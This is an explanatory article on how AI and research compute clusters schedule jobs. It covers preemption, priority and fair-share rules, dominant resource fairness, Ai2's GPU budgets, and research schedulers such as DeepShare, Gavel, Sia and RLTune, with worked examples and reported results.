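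On Meta's research clusters, a job can be preempted only after it has run for two hours, according to Lockwood's notes on *Revisiting Reliability in Large Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*. Under this rule, large jobs can start without the scheduler first emptying a big part of the cluster, and every job gets some work done before it has to stop.

Advance warning also reduces the work lost when a job is interrupted. The cloud company Together AI sells interruptible capacity at half its normal price and gives customers five minutes to wind down, according to its *Introducing preemptible compute*. Many jobs can save a checkpoint in that time, so the customer loses little finished work but must still wait for new chips and reload.

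### Priority levels

The simplest way to order a queue is to give each job a priority and always run the highest first. The classic example is Google's cluster manager Borg, which Google's engineers described publicly in 2015, after about a decade of use. Borg had four priority bands, from highest to lowest: monitoring, production, batch and best-effort. When there was no room for a high-priority task, Borg stopped lower-priority tasks, lowest first, and put them back in the queue.

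As an exception, Borg didn't let tasks in the production band preempt one another. Otherwise, a task that lost its place could have pushed out another with slightly lower priority, which could have pushed out a third.

Strict priority suits a company whose work falls into obvious classes. At Google, for example, a web search that a user is waiting for should come before an overnight data job. Strict priority is less suitable for a research laboratory, where most jobs are experiments and each researcher has a reason to think theirs is urgent. The lowest-priority jobs may also get no compute for as long as higher-priority work keeps arriving.

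If marking a job urgent is free, researchers will mark every job urgent, and the label will no longer help the scheduler choose. This problem is known as priority inflation. Google limited it by tying quotas to priorities and charging teams more for high-priority quota. It sold no more production quota than a cluster could supply. Everyone had unlimited quota at the lowest priority, but jobs at that level had no guarantee of ever running. Many teams still bought more high-priority quota than they needed, in case they grew.

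### Fair share

A fair-share scheduler looks at what each team has already received. Slurm, an open-source scheduler common on university and research clusters, gives each account a fair-share factor F between 0 and 1. For accounts at the top level of an organization, Slurm's documentation gives the formula as

F = 2^(−U/S),

where S is the portion of the cluster assigned to the account and U is the portion it has used, with old usage counting for less. An account that has used exactly its portion has a factor of 0.5. If it has used twice its portion, the factor is 0.25, and if it has used nothing, the factor is 1.

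Slurm halves the weight of past usage after each fixed period, called the half-life. ASU Research Computing's *FairShare Scheduling on Agave* describes a university cluster with a half-life of one week. If a user there with 10,000 hours of recent processor use and a fair-share factor of 0.5 stops running jobs, the factor rises to 0.71 after a week and 0.96 after four. A longer half-life would make a team wait longer after a big training run. With a short one, the team could soon compete on nearly equal terms with colleagues who had used almost nothing.

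Fair share is only one part of a job's priority. *Priority and Fair Trees* (2019), by SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, sets out the full calculation, which also includes the job's age in the queue, its size, the group of machines it needs and its service class. The scheduler multiplies each factor by a weight that the administrators choose, then adds the results.

These weights can decide which job goes first. Suppose fair share has a weight of 10,000 and age a weight of 2,000. A job from a team that has used twice its portion, and that has waited long enough for the full age score, gets 2,500 + 2,000 = 4,500 points. A new job from a team that has used exactly its portion gets 5,000 and goes first. With an age weight of 3,000, the older job would go first. A weight that is too small can also keep a factor from affecting the order. SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin* warns that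 if fair share has a weight of only 10, teams with factors of 0.595 and 0.500 end up with the same priority after rounding.

Some schedulers for AI clusters used to calculate fair shares only from what was running at the time. In an example from Nvidia, two teams have equal claims on spare chips, but one submits many small jobs and the other a single large one. Whenever a few chips become free, only a small job fits, so the second team can wait indefinitely. Nvidia's scheduler now records past use and lowers the first team's score as its hours add up. Over days or weeks, both teams then get their shares of computing time, even if one uses its share in occasional bursts.

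Fair share limits how much a team can gain by calling all its work urgent. But it counts an hour when a team's job leaves its GPU idle the same as an hour of valuable training, and someone still has to choose each team's share, S.

### Dominant resource fairness

A job uses ordinary processors and memory as well as accelerators, and some jobs need much more of one than another. If two users each get half the processors, the one whose jobs need a lot of memory may still have too little of it. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposed a way to share several resources at once.

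Dominant resource fairness, proposed by Ghodsi and colleagues, extends max-min fairness, which makes the smallest allocation as large as possible without giving any user more than they want. If three users share a cluster and one wants only 20% of it, the other two get 40% each. When there are several resources, the scheduler calculates each user's share of every resource, and the largest of these is the user's dominant share. The scheduler keeps the dominant shares equal and raises them together until a resource runs out.

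The paper's main example is a cluster with 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, which is 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. User B's tasks need 3 processors and 1 GB each, or 1/3 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory, so B's is processors. If A runs x tasks and B runs y, the allocation must satisfy

x + 3y ≤ 9 (processors),
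4x + y ≤ 18 (memory),
2x/9 = y/3 (equal dominant shares).

The largest solution is x = 3 and y = 2. A gets 3 processors and 12 GB, B gets 6 processors and 2 GB, and each has a dominant share of two thirds. This uses all the processors and leaves 4 GB of memory free. A scheduler can reach the same result without solving equations by always launching the next task from the user with the lower dominant share.

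Both users run more tasks than they would with half of the cluster each. With 4.5 processors and 9 GB, A could run 2.25 tasks and B 1.5, if tasks could be divided. Ghodsi and colleagues proved that this holds in general, so no user has a reason to demand an equal share of the cluster as a separate machine pool.

They also proved that users can't run more tasks by lying about what each task needs. If B claims to need 4.5 processors per task instead of 3, the rule still gives B 6 processors but only 1.33 GB of memory, enough for 1.33 real tasks instead of two. If B exaggerates memory, claiming 4 GB per task instead of 1, memory runs out first and B gets enough processors for only 1.8 tasks.

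No other lie would work for B in this example. To run more than two tasks, B would need more than 6 processors, which would put its dominant share above two thirds. The rule would then raise A's dominant share above two thirds too, so A would run more than three tasks and use more than 3 processors. Together they would need more than the 9 processors in the cluster.

This proof covers lies about what each task needs, but doesn't address how much the task is worth. A user can still submit pointless tasks or keep chips for later. Users may also gain a little by misstating their demands when those demands change over time and the scheduler takes past allocations into account. On an AI cluster, accelerators are usually the scarcest resource a job uses, so dominant resource fairness often amounts to sharing them equally. Users there are more tempted to lie about how urgent their jobs are than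 about what resources they need.

### Ai2 replaces priorities with budgets

At the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes open AI models, about 150 researchers share thousands of H100, B200 and B300 GPUs, in clusters of 88 to 1,024. According to Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, published in October 2026, their submitted jobs need two to three times as many GPUs as Ai2 has at any moment. This may slightly overstate the real need, since researchers who expect a long wait have a reason to submit jobs early.

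Ai2 used to order jobs by priority, and researchers could mark a job as protected from preemption. Each team had a limit on how many GPUs its protected jobs could hold at once. Unprotected jobs could exceed the limit when GPUs were idle.

Eventually every job the scheduler ran had high priority, and lower-priority jobs got no GPU time. Researchers also started jobs that did nothing, just to hold GPUs, because new debugging jobs took too long to start and finding an error requires trying one fix after another. Engineers spent most of their support time negotiating with the owners of protected jobs on faulty machines, which they couldn't repair until the jobs stopped.

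Ordinary self-interest was enough to cause this. A researcher who honestly marked a job as low priority would have waited behind everyone else, and one who gave up a parked GPU might not have got another for hours. Ai2 first tried stricter control over who could set priorities. It then gave important projects their own GPUs, but these sat idle whenever a project wasn't ready to use them, while other teams waited.

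The new system gives each project a share of GPU time instead of a set of GPUs. Managers set the shares in advance, based on the impact they expect from each line of research, and each manager divides a share among the projects under it. In an example from PyTorchKR's *Ai2의 GPU 인프라 개선 사례* (2026), a Korean summary of Ai2's account, one program gets 70% of a cluster and one of its projects gets half of that. The project is entitled to 35% of the cluster's time, however many jobs other projects submit.

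A share of a cluster's time is more flexible than a fixed set of chips. On a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, a 35% share equals about 358 GPUs running all month. A project that spends the first two weeks preparing data could in principle leave its GPUs to others, then use about 717 GPUs for the rest of the month. How far a scheduler allows this depends on how long it keeps track of past use.

The scheduler applies the managers' decisions through hierarchical fair share. This method generally starts at the top of the organization and finds the program furthest below its allotted share, then does the same among that program's projects until it reaches a job. A project therefore can't take time from another program just by submitting more jobs.

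Ai2 combined this with time-slicing. The scheduler guarantees a job a minimum running time, which counts against the project's budget, and may preempt the job after that. Jobs that don't use the budget can run on spare GPUs without a guarantee. Because every guarantee expires, the scheduler can regularly reclaim GPUs. If a cluster ran 1,000 single-GPU jobs with four-hour guarantees and evenly spread starting times, a guarantee would expire about every 14 seconds. A short debugging job could then start almost immediately, even on a full cluster.

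A project that leaves a job idle now wastes its own budget, and high priority now uses up a limited total of protected time. When a machine develops a fault, its jobs come off it once they have had their minimum time, so an engineer no longer has to persuade their owners to stop them.

Ai2 measured the results over a 30-day trial, according to PyTorchKR. Projects received 98% of the GPU time that managers had promised them, and the worst-off of the 15 team allocations received 90%. The slowest tenth of debugging jobs waited two hours or more before the change, and 30 seconds or more after it. Machine repairs that needed a person fell by 74%. Occupancy was 98% both before and after, but it is a poor measure of a scheduler because a parked job counts as occupying its GPUs.

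These are Ai2's own figures, and it had no second cluster running under the old rules during the same 30 days for comparison. A quiet month could explain a modest fall in waiting time, but is unlikely to explain a 240-fold one. The 98% figure shows that the scheduler carried out the managers' plan, but not whether the plan put GPUs on the best research, which is much harder to measure.

The change also had drawbacks. Interactive sessions, in which a researcher works directly on a GPU, now have at most eight hours of protection, which hurts researchers who want longer ones. Ai2 was also still investigating fragmentation, where free GPUs are spread across the cluster in pieces too small for a large job. Fragmentation matters a good deal because Ai2 built its clusters mainly for large training jobs.

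### Research schedulers that promise a minimum

Other recent schedulers also guarantee a minimum of service and lend out the rest. *GFS* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) forecasts how many GPUs each organization will need and offers the remainder to low-priority jobs for a guaranteed time. It preempted these jobs 33% less often and cut their waiting time by 44%. On a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs, the benefit was about $460,000 a month, or less than $50 per GPU, which is a small fraction of what a modern GPU costs to rent.

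DeepShare makes its promise to teams. Each team has a quota of GPUs and marks its jobs as guaranteed, which count against the quota, or best-effort, which run on spare chips. The scheduler then tracks how much of its entitlement each team is getting:

Q = A / min(q, D),

where A is the number of GPUs that the team's guaranteed jobs have, q is its quota and D is the number those jobs need. A team with a quota of 32 that needs 64 and has 24 gets Q = 24/32 = 0.75. If it claimed to need 100, Q would still be 0.75, so exaggerating beyond the quota gains nothing. A team that needs only 12 GPUs and has them gets Q = 1, and the other 20 are available for lending.

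DeepShare runs guaranteed jobs from the team with the lowest Q first, and it smooths Q so that brief changes don't affect the order. Predicted running time decides the order only among jobs from teams with similar values. This keeps a stream of short jobs from going ahead of jobs from a team that is still owed GPUs.

When there is no room for a guaranteed job, DeepShare preempts only best-effort jobs. It gives each one a score of (1 + 0.5C)/T, where T is the predicted number of hours left and C measures the disruption from earlier preemptions, and stops the job with the lowest score. Among jobs with no earlier preemptions, one with ten hours left scores 0.1 and one with an hour left scores 1. The scheduler therefore usually spares nearly finished jobs, and C makes it less likely to interrupt the same job repeatedly.

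Wang and colleagues first tested these rules in simulation by replaying old job records, including a set of 3,200 jobs from a university cluster with 219 GPUs. The table compares DeepShare with other rules and with what happened on the real cluster.

| Scheduling rule | Average Q | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed quotas, first come, first served | 1.00 | 27 hours |
| Fixed quotas, shortest job first | 1.00 | 12 hours |
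| Tiresias, an earlier research scheduler | 0.15 | 24 hours |
| The cluster's actual records | 0.75 | 74 minutes |
| DeepShare | 1.00 | 19 minutes |

The first row is a poor comparison because its simulated quotas were probably much stricter than the real ones. The real cluster also had fixed quotas and ran jobs in order of arrival, but its jobs waited 74 minutes rather than 27 hours. The fall from 74 minutes to 19 better indicates what DeepShare might achieve, although it compares the real cluster with a simulation.

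The second set was the public record of 23,859 jobs from 2020. Jobs in this set waited an average of 18 minutes under DeepShare and 33 under Lucid, and GPU utilization was 71% instead of 55%. Part of the improvement came from letting two jobs share a GPU when DeepShare predicted that they wouldn't slow each other much. Jobs finished only 6% sooner on average because they spent most of their time running rather than waiting.

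Wang and colleagues also ran 50 jobs on a real cluster of 16 A100s. With GPU sharing allowed in both cases, the average wait fell from 691 seconds under fixed quotas to 233 seconds, and jobs finished 34% sooner. Teams had at least 95% of their entitlement in 93% of the scheduler's checks.

Another experiment tested DeepShare with every use of Q switched off. The proportion of checks in which teams had at least 95% of their entitlement fell from about 92% to 66%, while GPU utilization stayed about the same or rose slightly. At least with these jobs, Q therefore helped teams get their entitlement while reducing GPU utilization very little, if at all.

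None of the jobs on the 16-GPU cluster needed more than four GPUs, and Wang and colleagues consider their results most relevant to clusters with tens of GPUs or a few hundred. A replay of old records also can't show how researchers would respond to new rules, and such responses ruined the priority system at Ai2. Under DeepShare, a team could still hold GPUs with a guaranteed job that does nothing, since the scheduler never preempts guaranteed jobs and the quota counts GPUs held at one moment, not hours used. Ai2's trial is stronger evidence of how researchers respond, because real researchers had a chance to exploit the new rules, though DeepShare's tests are better at separating the effect of one rule from another.

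### Do budgets just move the dispute to managers?

A researcher who used to mark every job as high priority can now tell a manager that every project is vital. Ai2 accepts that arguments over priority have moved from individual jobs to project budgets, and presents this as the main benefit, because managers now debate each project's share in an open process, whereas engineers used to settle disputes job by job.

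Budgets are likely to be inflated less than priority labels because their shares can't add up to more than 100%, whereas every job on a cluster can be labeled high priority. A manager who gives one project more has to give another less, and the people who lose out can see it. Managers also make these choices far less often than researchers submit jobs, and they have more authority to make them than an engineer trying to repair a machine.

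But a manager's mistake affects every job in a project until the next budget. Former Google researchers complained that leaders favored work that was easy to justify, and a budget set by managers may have the same bias. Small, speculative projects are especially vulnerable in a large organization. If a program gets 10% of a cluster, a team gets 10% of the program's share, and a project gets 10% of the team's share, the project gets 0.1% of the cluster, or about one GPU out of 1,024. Borrowing idle GPUs won't help much when demand is two to three times supply.

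An organization can keep some GPU time outside the main budget for such projects, as Google does with its pool for individual researchers. It can also set budgets more often, so that researchers who get a surprising result don't have to wait months for more GPU time. But managers would then argue over budgets more often, and researchers would spend more time preparing for those arguments.

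## How jobs are matched to faster and slower chips

After a scheduler picks a job, it has to choose which chips will run it. Most large clusters contain several generations of chips, because their owners keep the old ones running when they buy new ones. Some jobs run much faster on a new chip and others barely benefit, so the most important job may not make the best use of the newest chips.

*Heterogeneity-Aware Cluster Scheduling Policies for Deep Learning Workloads* (Narayanan, Santhanam and colleagues, 2020) compared two Nvidia chips, the K80 and the newer V100. ResNet-50, an image recognition model, trained almost ten times as fast on the V100, while A3C, a program that learns to play video games, trained only twice as fast. A job gains little from a faster chip if it spends much of its time waiting for data or for an ordinary processor. The V100 cost more to rent, so A3C got more training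 per dollar on the K80.

### Total output and fairness

In a hypothetical cluster with one new chip and one old chip, job A runs 4 times as fast on the new chip as on the old one, and job B runs 1.5 times as fast. The table gives each job's speed as a multiple of its speed on the old chip.

| Allocation | Job A | Job B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on the new chip, B on the old | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| B on the new chip, A on the old | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
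| Each job spends half its time on each chip | 2.5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |

Giving A the new chip produces the most work, but B runs 25% faster under an equal split. Any other division has the same conflict between total work and B's speed, because moving a tenth of the new chip's time from B to A adds 0.3 to A's speed and takes 0.05 from B's.

The same numbers can be used to work out how much importance should count. Let v_A and v_B be the value of an hour of each job's work on the old chip. If A gets the new chip, the two jobs together produce 4v_A + v_B of value per hour. If B gets it, they produce v_A + 1.5v_B. B should therefore get the new chip only if v_B is more than six times v_A. If B is only twice as important as A, the company gets more value by giving the new chip to A.

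### Gavel's method

Narayanan and colleagues built a scheduler called Gavel that makes this calculation for a whole cluster. It starts with a table T of speeds, in which T_mj is the speed of job m on chip type j. It then looks for a second table, X, in which X_mj is the fraction of time that job m should spend on chip type j. A job's effective throughput is its average speed over all its chips, weighted by time:

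throughput(m) = Σ_j T_mj X_mj.

Job A's effective throughput under the equal split, for example, is 4 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5.

A job's fractions in X can't add up to more than 1, because the job can't run in two places at once. The jobs together also can't use more chips of any type than the cluster has. Within these limits, an optimization program finds the X that best meets the administrators' goal, such as maximizing total throughput, finishing a batch of jobs as early as possible, or minimizing cost.

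If the goal is fairness, Gavel divides each job's throughput by what the job would get from an equal share of every chip, and maximizes the lowest ratio. For A and B alone, this produces the equal split. Both jobs are already running all the time, so Gavel can't give B extra hours on the old chip to make up for losing time on the new one.

When there are more jobs than chips, such trades become possible. Narayanan and colleagues give an example with three jobs that share one new and one old chip:

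| Job | Speed on the new chip (old = 1) | Share of the new chip | Share of the old chip | Throughput under Gavel | Throughput under an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 45% | 0% | 1.82 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 3 | 45% | 9% | 1.45 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 2 | 9% | 91% | 1.09 | 1.00 |

Job 3 loses most of its time on the new chip and gets nearly all the time on the old one. Every job runs 9% faster than under an equal split, and the total rises from 4.00 to 4.36. The total could reach a maximum of 5, but only if job 1 kept the new chip all the time while the other two shared the old one.

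Users can sometimes gain by lying to this kind of scheduler. If the owner of job 3 claims that it runs 2.5 times as fast on the new chip, when it really runs twice as fast, Gavel has to give it 15% of the new chip to make its ratio match the others. Its real throughput rises from 1.09 to 1.15, and the other two jobs slow down by 4%. Dominant resource fairness prevents lies about what a task needs, but it deals with resources such as processors and memory, which can't replace each other. Narayanan and colleagues cite a proof that when resources are interchangeable, no fair-sharing rule can at the same time prevent lying, waste nothing and leave everyone at least as well off as with a private share. Gavel can measure speeds while jobs run, which gives users fewer chances to lie.

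To carry out the plan, Gavel works in rounds of about six minutes. In each round it gives priority to the jobs furthest behind their planned share of a chip type, and moves jobs between chips. A job must save a checkpoint and reload it each time it moves, which took under five seconds for the small models in the study. In later tests on other models, restarts took 25 to 250 seconds. A job that spent 250 seconds of every six-minute round restarting would lose more than two thirds of its time, so such jobs need much longer rounds.

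On a real cluster of 48 GPUs of three types, jobs took an average of 3.6 hours from submission to completion under Gavel, compared with 5.0 hours under a fair-sharing rule that ignored differences between chips. In simulations of a 108-GPU cluster, Gavel cut completion times by a factor of up to 3.5.

In another simulation, minimizing cost instead of maximizing throughput cut Gavel's costs by a factor of about 1.4, but 35% of jobs missed their deadlines because Gavel had put them on cheap, slow chips. When the deadlines were added as constraints, every job finished on time and costs still fell by a factor of 1.23.

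### Keeping a job's chips together

A large job's speed also depends on where its chips are, because they have to exchange results at every training step. Suppose each step takes 1 second of computing on old chips, plus 0.1 seconds to exchange results within a server or 0.5 seconds between servers. Scattering the job across servers lengthens the step from 1.1 seconds to 1.5. On chips that compute four times as fast, it lengthens the step from 0.35 seconds to 0.75. The scattered fast chips are then only about 1.5 times as fast as old chips in one server. Gavel can account for this by listing each chip type twice in its table of speeds, once for chips in the same server and once for chips in different servers.

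Placing jobs well gets harder as jobs come and go, leaving free GPUs scattered across the cluster. If eight servers each have one free GPU, a job that needs a whole server can't start. To avoid this, the scheduler can pack small jobs onto a few servers, but jobs on the same server may slow each other down because they share its processors, memory and network connection. It also helps to know how long each job will run, since one long job can keep a server from emptying. Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles* describes using AI to predict how long virtual machines (rented shares of a server) will last, so that more servers stay empty for large customers and for maintenance.

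Many of Google's TPU jobs also need chips that form a particular physical mesh. A job that needs thousands of connected chips may never start if the free ones are scattered across data centers. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's scheduler sometimes has to evict other jobs to clear a suitable space. The scheduler tends to evict medium-sized jobs, because the largest take too long to restart and the smallest usually finish soon anyway.

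Google also leaves some machines partly idle so that urgent jobs can start quickly. Jobs of every size had all their chips available at once more than 95% of the time. This figure covers only Google's internal work and doesn't measure how long jobs waited to start.

### Jobs that can change size

Gavel assumes that each job needs a fixed number of chips. But many training jobs can run on two chips or on sixteen, so a scheduler can shrink them when the cluster is busy and expand them when it is quiet. This makes it easier to use odd-sized groups of free chips, but the scheduler needs information about how much each job gains from additional chips.

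Adding chips to a training job helps most when the job also uses a larger batch, the set of examples a model processes before each update to its weights. However, each example in a larger batch usually contributes less to learning. The scheduler in *Pollux* (2020) therefore rates jobs by goodput, which is examples per second multiplied by progress per example. If doubling a job's chips lets it process 1.8 times as many examples per second, but each is worth 10% less, goodput rises by a factor of 1.62, and another job might make better use of the extra chips.

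Pollux runs a small program beside each job that adjusts the job's batch size and reports its expected goodput with different numbers of chips. A central scheduler then reassigns chips across the cluster, accounting for fairness, the delay from moving jobs and network congestion.

Pollux treats all chips as the same type. Subramanya, Arfeen and colleagues (2023), in *Sia*, combined its flexible job sizes with Gavel's attention to chip types. Their scheduler, Sia, estimates each job's goodput for every combination of chip type and number that it may use, then divides by the job's lowest value so that different jobs are comparable. In their example, a cluster has two chips of type X and four of type Y:

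| | 1 X | 2 X | 1 Y | 2 Y | 4 Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Job 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Sia gives job 1 all four Y chips and job 2 both X chips, for a total of 8. The reverse assignment gives a total of 4.

To fill in this table with little testing, Sia first runs a job on one chip of each type, which takes less than 20 seconds per type on average. If it later measures the job's speed on eight X chips, it estimates the speed on eight Y chips from the ratio between the single-chip speeds. The estimate can be too high when Y is the faster type, because faster chips spend a larger share of each step exchanging results. Sia replaces the estimate with measurements once the job has run on several Y chips.

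Sia also avoids moving jobs for small gains. It multiplies the estimated goodput of any new assignment by

r = (T − N·S)/(T + S),

where T is the job's age, N is the number of times it has restarted and S is the time lost in each restart. For a job that is 60 minutes old and has restarted twice, losing four minutes each time, r is 52/64, or about 0.81. New chips must therefore be at least 23% better for the job before a move is worthwhile.

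To limit fragmentation, Sia gives a job 1, 2, 4 or 8 GPUs within an eight-GPU server, or several whole servers. With 100 such servers, that leaves 103 possible job sizes instead of 800. When the assigned sizes don't fit on the free GPUs, Sia evicts a few jobs and tries again, which happened rarely. The restrictions don't seem to slow jobs much. On a simulated cluster with only one chip type, where Pollux should do best, jobs took 1.9 hours on average under Sia and 2.0 under Pollux.

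Subramanya and colleagues ran 30 jobs on a real cluster of 44 GPUs of three types. Jobs took half as long as under Gavel and 50–65% as long as under Pollux. They also simulated a 64-GPU cluster with jobs based on records from three real systems. The table gives average completion times.

| Source of the jobs | Sia | Pollux | Gavel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft cluster | 0.6 hours | 1.0 hours | 1.9 hours |
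| Helios cluster | 0.7 hours | 1.0 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Newer commercial system | 0.7 hours | 1.5 hours | 11.3 hours |

Gavel did badly on the newer workload because up to 100 jobs arrived in an hour. Sia and Pollux could shrink the running jobs to one GPU each, but Gavel had to keep swapping jobs in and out, and the restarts used up time on chips that were already scarce.

Flexible batch sizes may be less useful for the largest training runs, because changing the batch size can affect how well the finished model performs and researchers may want to keep it fixed. Sia allows a fixed batch size but then has fewer scheduling options. The largest model in the tests had 2.8 billion weights and appeared only in simulation, and a model with a trillion weights is more than 350 times as large. The results are better evidence for sharing chips among experiments than for managing a laboratory's main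 training run.

### Schedulers that learn from past jobs

Gavel, Pollux and Sia all need estimates of how fast each job would run on chips it may never have used. Cloud companies often can't get these estimates because customers keep their models private. Speeds also change over time. According to Wongpanich and colleagues, Google's programs run inefficiently on a new type of TPU at first and improve as engineers adapt the software to it. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) suggests that AI agents could describe their jobs' memory, computing and communication needs in more detail, which would help schedulers place them. Testing new jobs quickly without delaying other work remains an open problem.

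*Hybrid Learning and Optimization-Based Dynamic Scheduling for DL Workloads* (Dongare, Khan and colleagues, 2025) describes RLTune, a scheduler designed to avoid the problem because it doesn't require data on a job's speed on each chip. RLTune uses reinforcement learning to rank up to 256 waiting jobs by features such as job size, waiting time and the number of free GPUs. One feature measures fragmentation as the sum of the squares of the number of free GPUs on each server, divided by the total number free. It equals 64/8 = 8 when eight free GPUs are on one server and 8/8 = 1 when they are spread across eight servers. An optimization program then decides whether to pack the highest-ranked jobs together or spread them out.

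During training, a simulator ran each batch of 256 jobs twice, once under an ordinary rule and once under RLTune. The reward was RLTune's improvement on a chosen measure, such as waiting time. The jobs came from traces (records of past jobs) from Microsoft's Philly cluster in 2017 and the Helios and Alibaba clusters in 2020. Dongare and colleagues trained RLTune on 90% of each trace and tested it on the rest. They compared it with rules such as first come, first served and shortest job first, Slurm's priority formula, and two earlier reinforcement-learning schedulers.

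Dongare and colleagues reported that RLTune cut queueing delay by up to 81% and completion times by up to 70%, and raised occupancy, which they call utilization, by up to 20%. Typical gains were smaller. In nine comparisons with simple rules, occupancy improved by 1% to 20%, and on the Alibaba trace jobs took 1.3% longer to complete than under F1, a formula that other researchers had derived from simulations. RLTune also didn't always carry over to a new setting, and a version trained against one rule made waits about 4% longer when tested with two others.

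The results on Helios are probably more reliable than those on Philly. On Helios, jobs waited an average of 1.2 hours under RLTune, 1.7 hours under the better of the earlier learned schedulers and 2.0 hours under first come, first served. On Philly, the average running time (completion time minus wait) was 14.3 hours under RLTune and 7.6 hours under first come, first served. Reordering a queue shouldn't double running times, so the two schedulers may have received different jobs.

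Dongare and colleagues also submitted 1,024 jobs to a real cluster of 13 old GPUs. RLTune finished them in about 7.3 days, compared with 9.8 under Slurm. However, Slurm's priority formula weighted every factor equally, and an administrator might have chosen better weights. The paper doesn't compare RLTune directly with Gavel, Pollux or Sia, so it isn't clear how much a scheduler loses by not measuring speeds.

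### What a replay of old jobs leaves out

Traces record how long a job ran on the chips it got, but not how long it would have run on others, which is the information that matters most for matching jobs to chips. Narayanan and colleagues therefore built their simulated workloads from 26 types of job whose speeds they had measured. Subramanya and colleagues replaced each recorded job with one of a few models of similar size. The simulated benefit of good matching depends on these substitutes, and could be larger or smaller with real jobs.

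Replays also keep the original submission times, although researchers often wait for one result before they submit the next job. On a real cluster, a slow scheduler would delay those later submissions, so the queue would grow more slowly. Gavel's average of 11.3 hours may be partly due to the fixed submission times.

Simulators can also be more accurate for one scheduler than for another. The simulator that Subramanya and colleagues used came within 5% of the real results for Sia and Gavel, but it predicted much better results for Pollux than Pollux achieved on the real cluster, partly because their changes to the simulator helped Pollux. That error favored a competing scheduler, but in another study a similar error could favor the one the researchers are proposing.

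### A scheduling rule written by AI

Google has tested a new placement rule for Borg, its cluster manager, in its own data centers. Google wanted to reduce stranded capacity, such as free processors on a machine that has run out of memory. It found the rule using AlphaEvolve, an AI system in which language models write programs, automatic tests score them, and the models then try to improve the best ones (Google DeepMind, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025).

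The rule ranks the machines that have room for a job. If c is the fraction of a machine's free processors that the job would use, and m is the fraction of its free memory, the machine's score is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and Borg favors the machine with the highest score. The last two terms add up to at least 2, and are smallest when c and m are equal. For example, a job that would use half of one machine's free processors and half of its free memory gives that machine a score of −3. A second machine has the same number of free processors but five times as much free memory, so c is 0.5, m is 0.1 and the score is −5.8. Borg chooses the first machine, where the remaining processors and memory stay in balance. On the second, the job would leave a lot of memory with few processors to use it.

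According to Google DeepMind, Borg had used the rule for over a year by May 2025, and it recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide compute. Google chose the rule over one based on deep reinforcement learning because it worked better and engineers could read and debug it, which is much harder with a neural network such as RLTune's. In a 2026 update, also titled *AlphaEvolve*, Google DeepMind called the system a core component of its infrastructure but gave no newer figure for the scheduling rule.

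The 0.7% is Google's own figure, but it comes from machines doing real work, so it avoids the main weaknesses of a replay. The rule accounts for only processors and memory, and doesn't determine which AI jobs should get Google's newest TPUs.

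## How load is measured

To send work to the least busy machine, a scheduler must estimate how busy each machine is. It can't measure this exactly, because load changes from one millisecond to the next and readings take time to collect. If the estimate is poor, the scheduler can send work to a full machine while another sits idle.

### Load on ordinary processors

The Linux operating system has a well-documented way to estimate load. Linux has to assign many small tasks to a processor's cores, each of which runs one task at a time. Some chips have a few fast cores and several slower ones that use less power.

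Linux uses a method called per-entity load tracking. It divides time into periods of 1,024 microseconds, or about a millisecond, and records the fraction of each period that a task spent running. It then takes a weighted average, which Linux kernel documentation's *Schedutil* gives as

load = (u₀ + u₁y + u₂y² + …) / (1 + y + y² + …),

where u₀ is the fraction for the latest period, u₁ is the fraction for the one before, and so on. Linux sets y so that y³² = 0.5, which makes y about 0.979. A period's weight therefore halves every 32 periods, and the last 32 milliseconds count as much as everything before them. Linux multiplies the result by 1,024, the score of a task that never stops running on the largest core.

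If a task starts from zero and runs nonstop on the largest core, its load after t milliseconds is about

1024 × (1 − 2^(−t/32)).

That gives 512 after 32 milliseconds and 768 after 64. With a shorter half-life, Linux would react sooner to a change, but it would also treat a brief burst as steady work.

Running time alone can understate the demand of tasks that share a core. If two tasks that never sleep share one, each runs half the time and scores about 512, although each could use the whole core. Linux therefore also keeps a "runnable" average, which includes the time a task spends waiting to run. In this example, that average rises toward 1,024 for both tasks.

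### Moving a task to a faster core

Linux rates each core's capacity by multiplying the work it does per clock cycle by its highest clock speed, then scales the results so that the largest core gets 1,024. The same task takes up more of a slower core's time. In an example from the Linux kernel document *Capacity Aware Scheduling*, a task that keeps the largest core busy 25% of the time keeps a core with a third of the capacity busy 75% of the time.

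Linux gives this task the same load on either core by slowing the clock it uses for the average on the smaller core, where three milliseconds of running count as one. When the core goes idle, the clock jumps forward to the real time, so the missing milliseconds count as idle time, as they would on the largest core.

Before this change, Linux multiplied each period's contribution by the core's capacity. Guittot's *Update scale invariance of PELT* (2018), the patch that introduced the slower clock, pointed out that under the old method a task's load could never exceed the capacity of its core. A nonstop task on a half-speed core took 138 milliseconds to reach 486, compared with 60 under the new method. The table gives the times under the new method. Its last column comes from Linux Plumbers Conference slides.

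| Load of a nonstop task | Largest core | Half the capacity | A third of the capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (25%) | 13 ms | 26 ms | 39 ms |
| 486 (47.5%) | 30 ms | 60 ms | 90 ms |
| 972 (95%) | 138 ms | 276 ms | 414 ms |

When a task wakes up, Linux looks for a core that the task fits. The task's load must be below 80% of the core's capacity, which leaves room for the load to grow. A task with a load of 256 would use 91% of a core with a capacity of 280, so Linux treats it as too big for that core.

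This check happens when a task wakes up, so it may come too late or not at all for a task that never sleeps. Linux therefore also checks for "misfit" tasks when it balances load between cores. If a running task needs more capacity than its core has, Linux can move it to a core with more.

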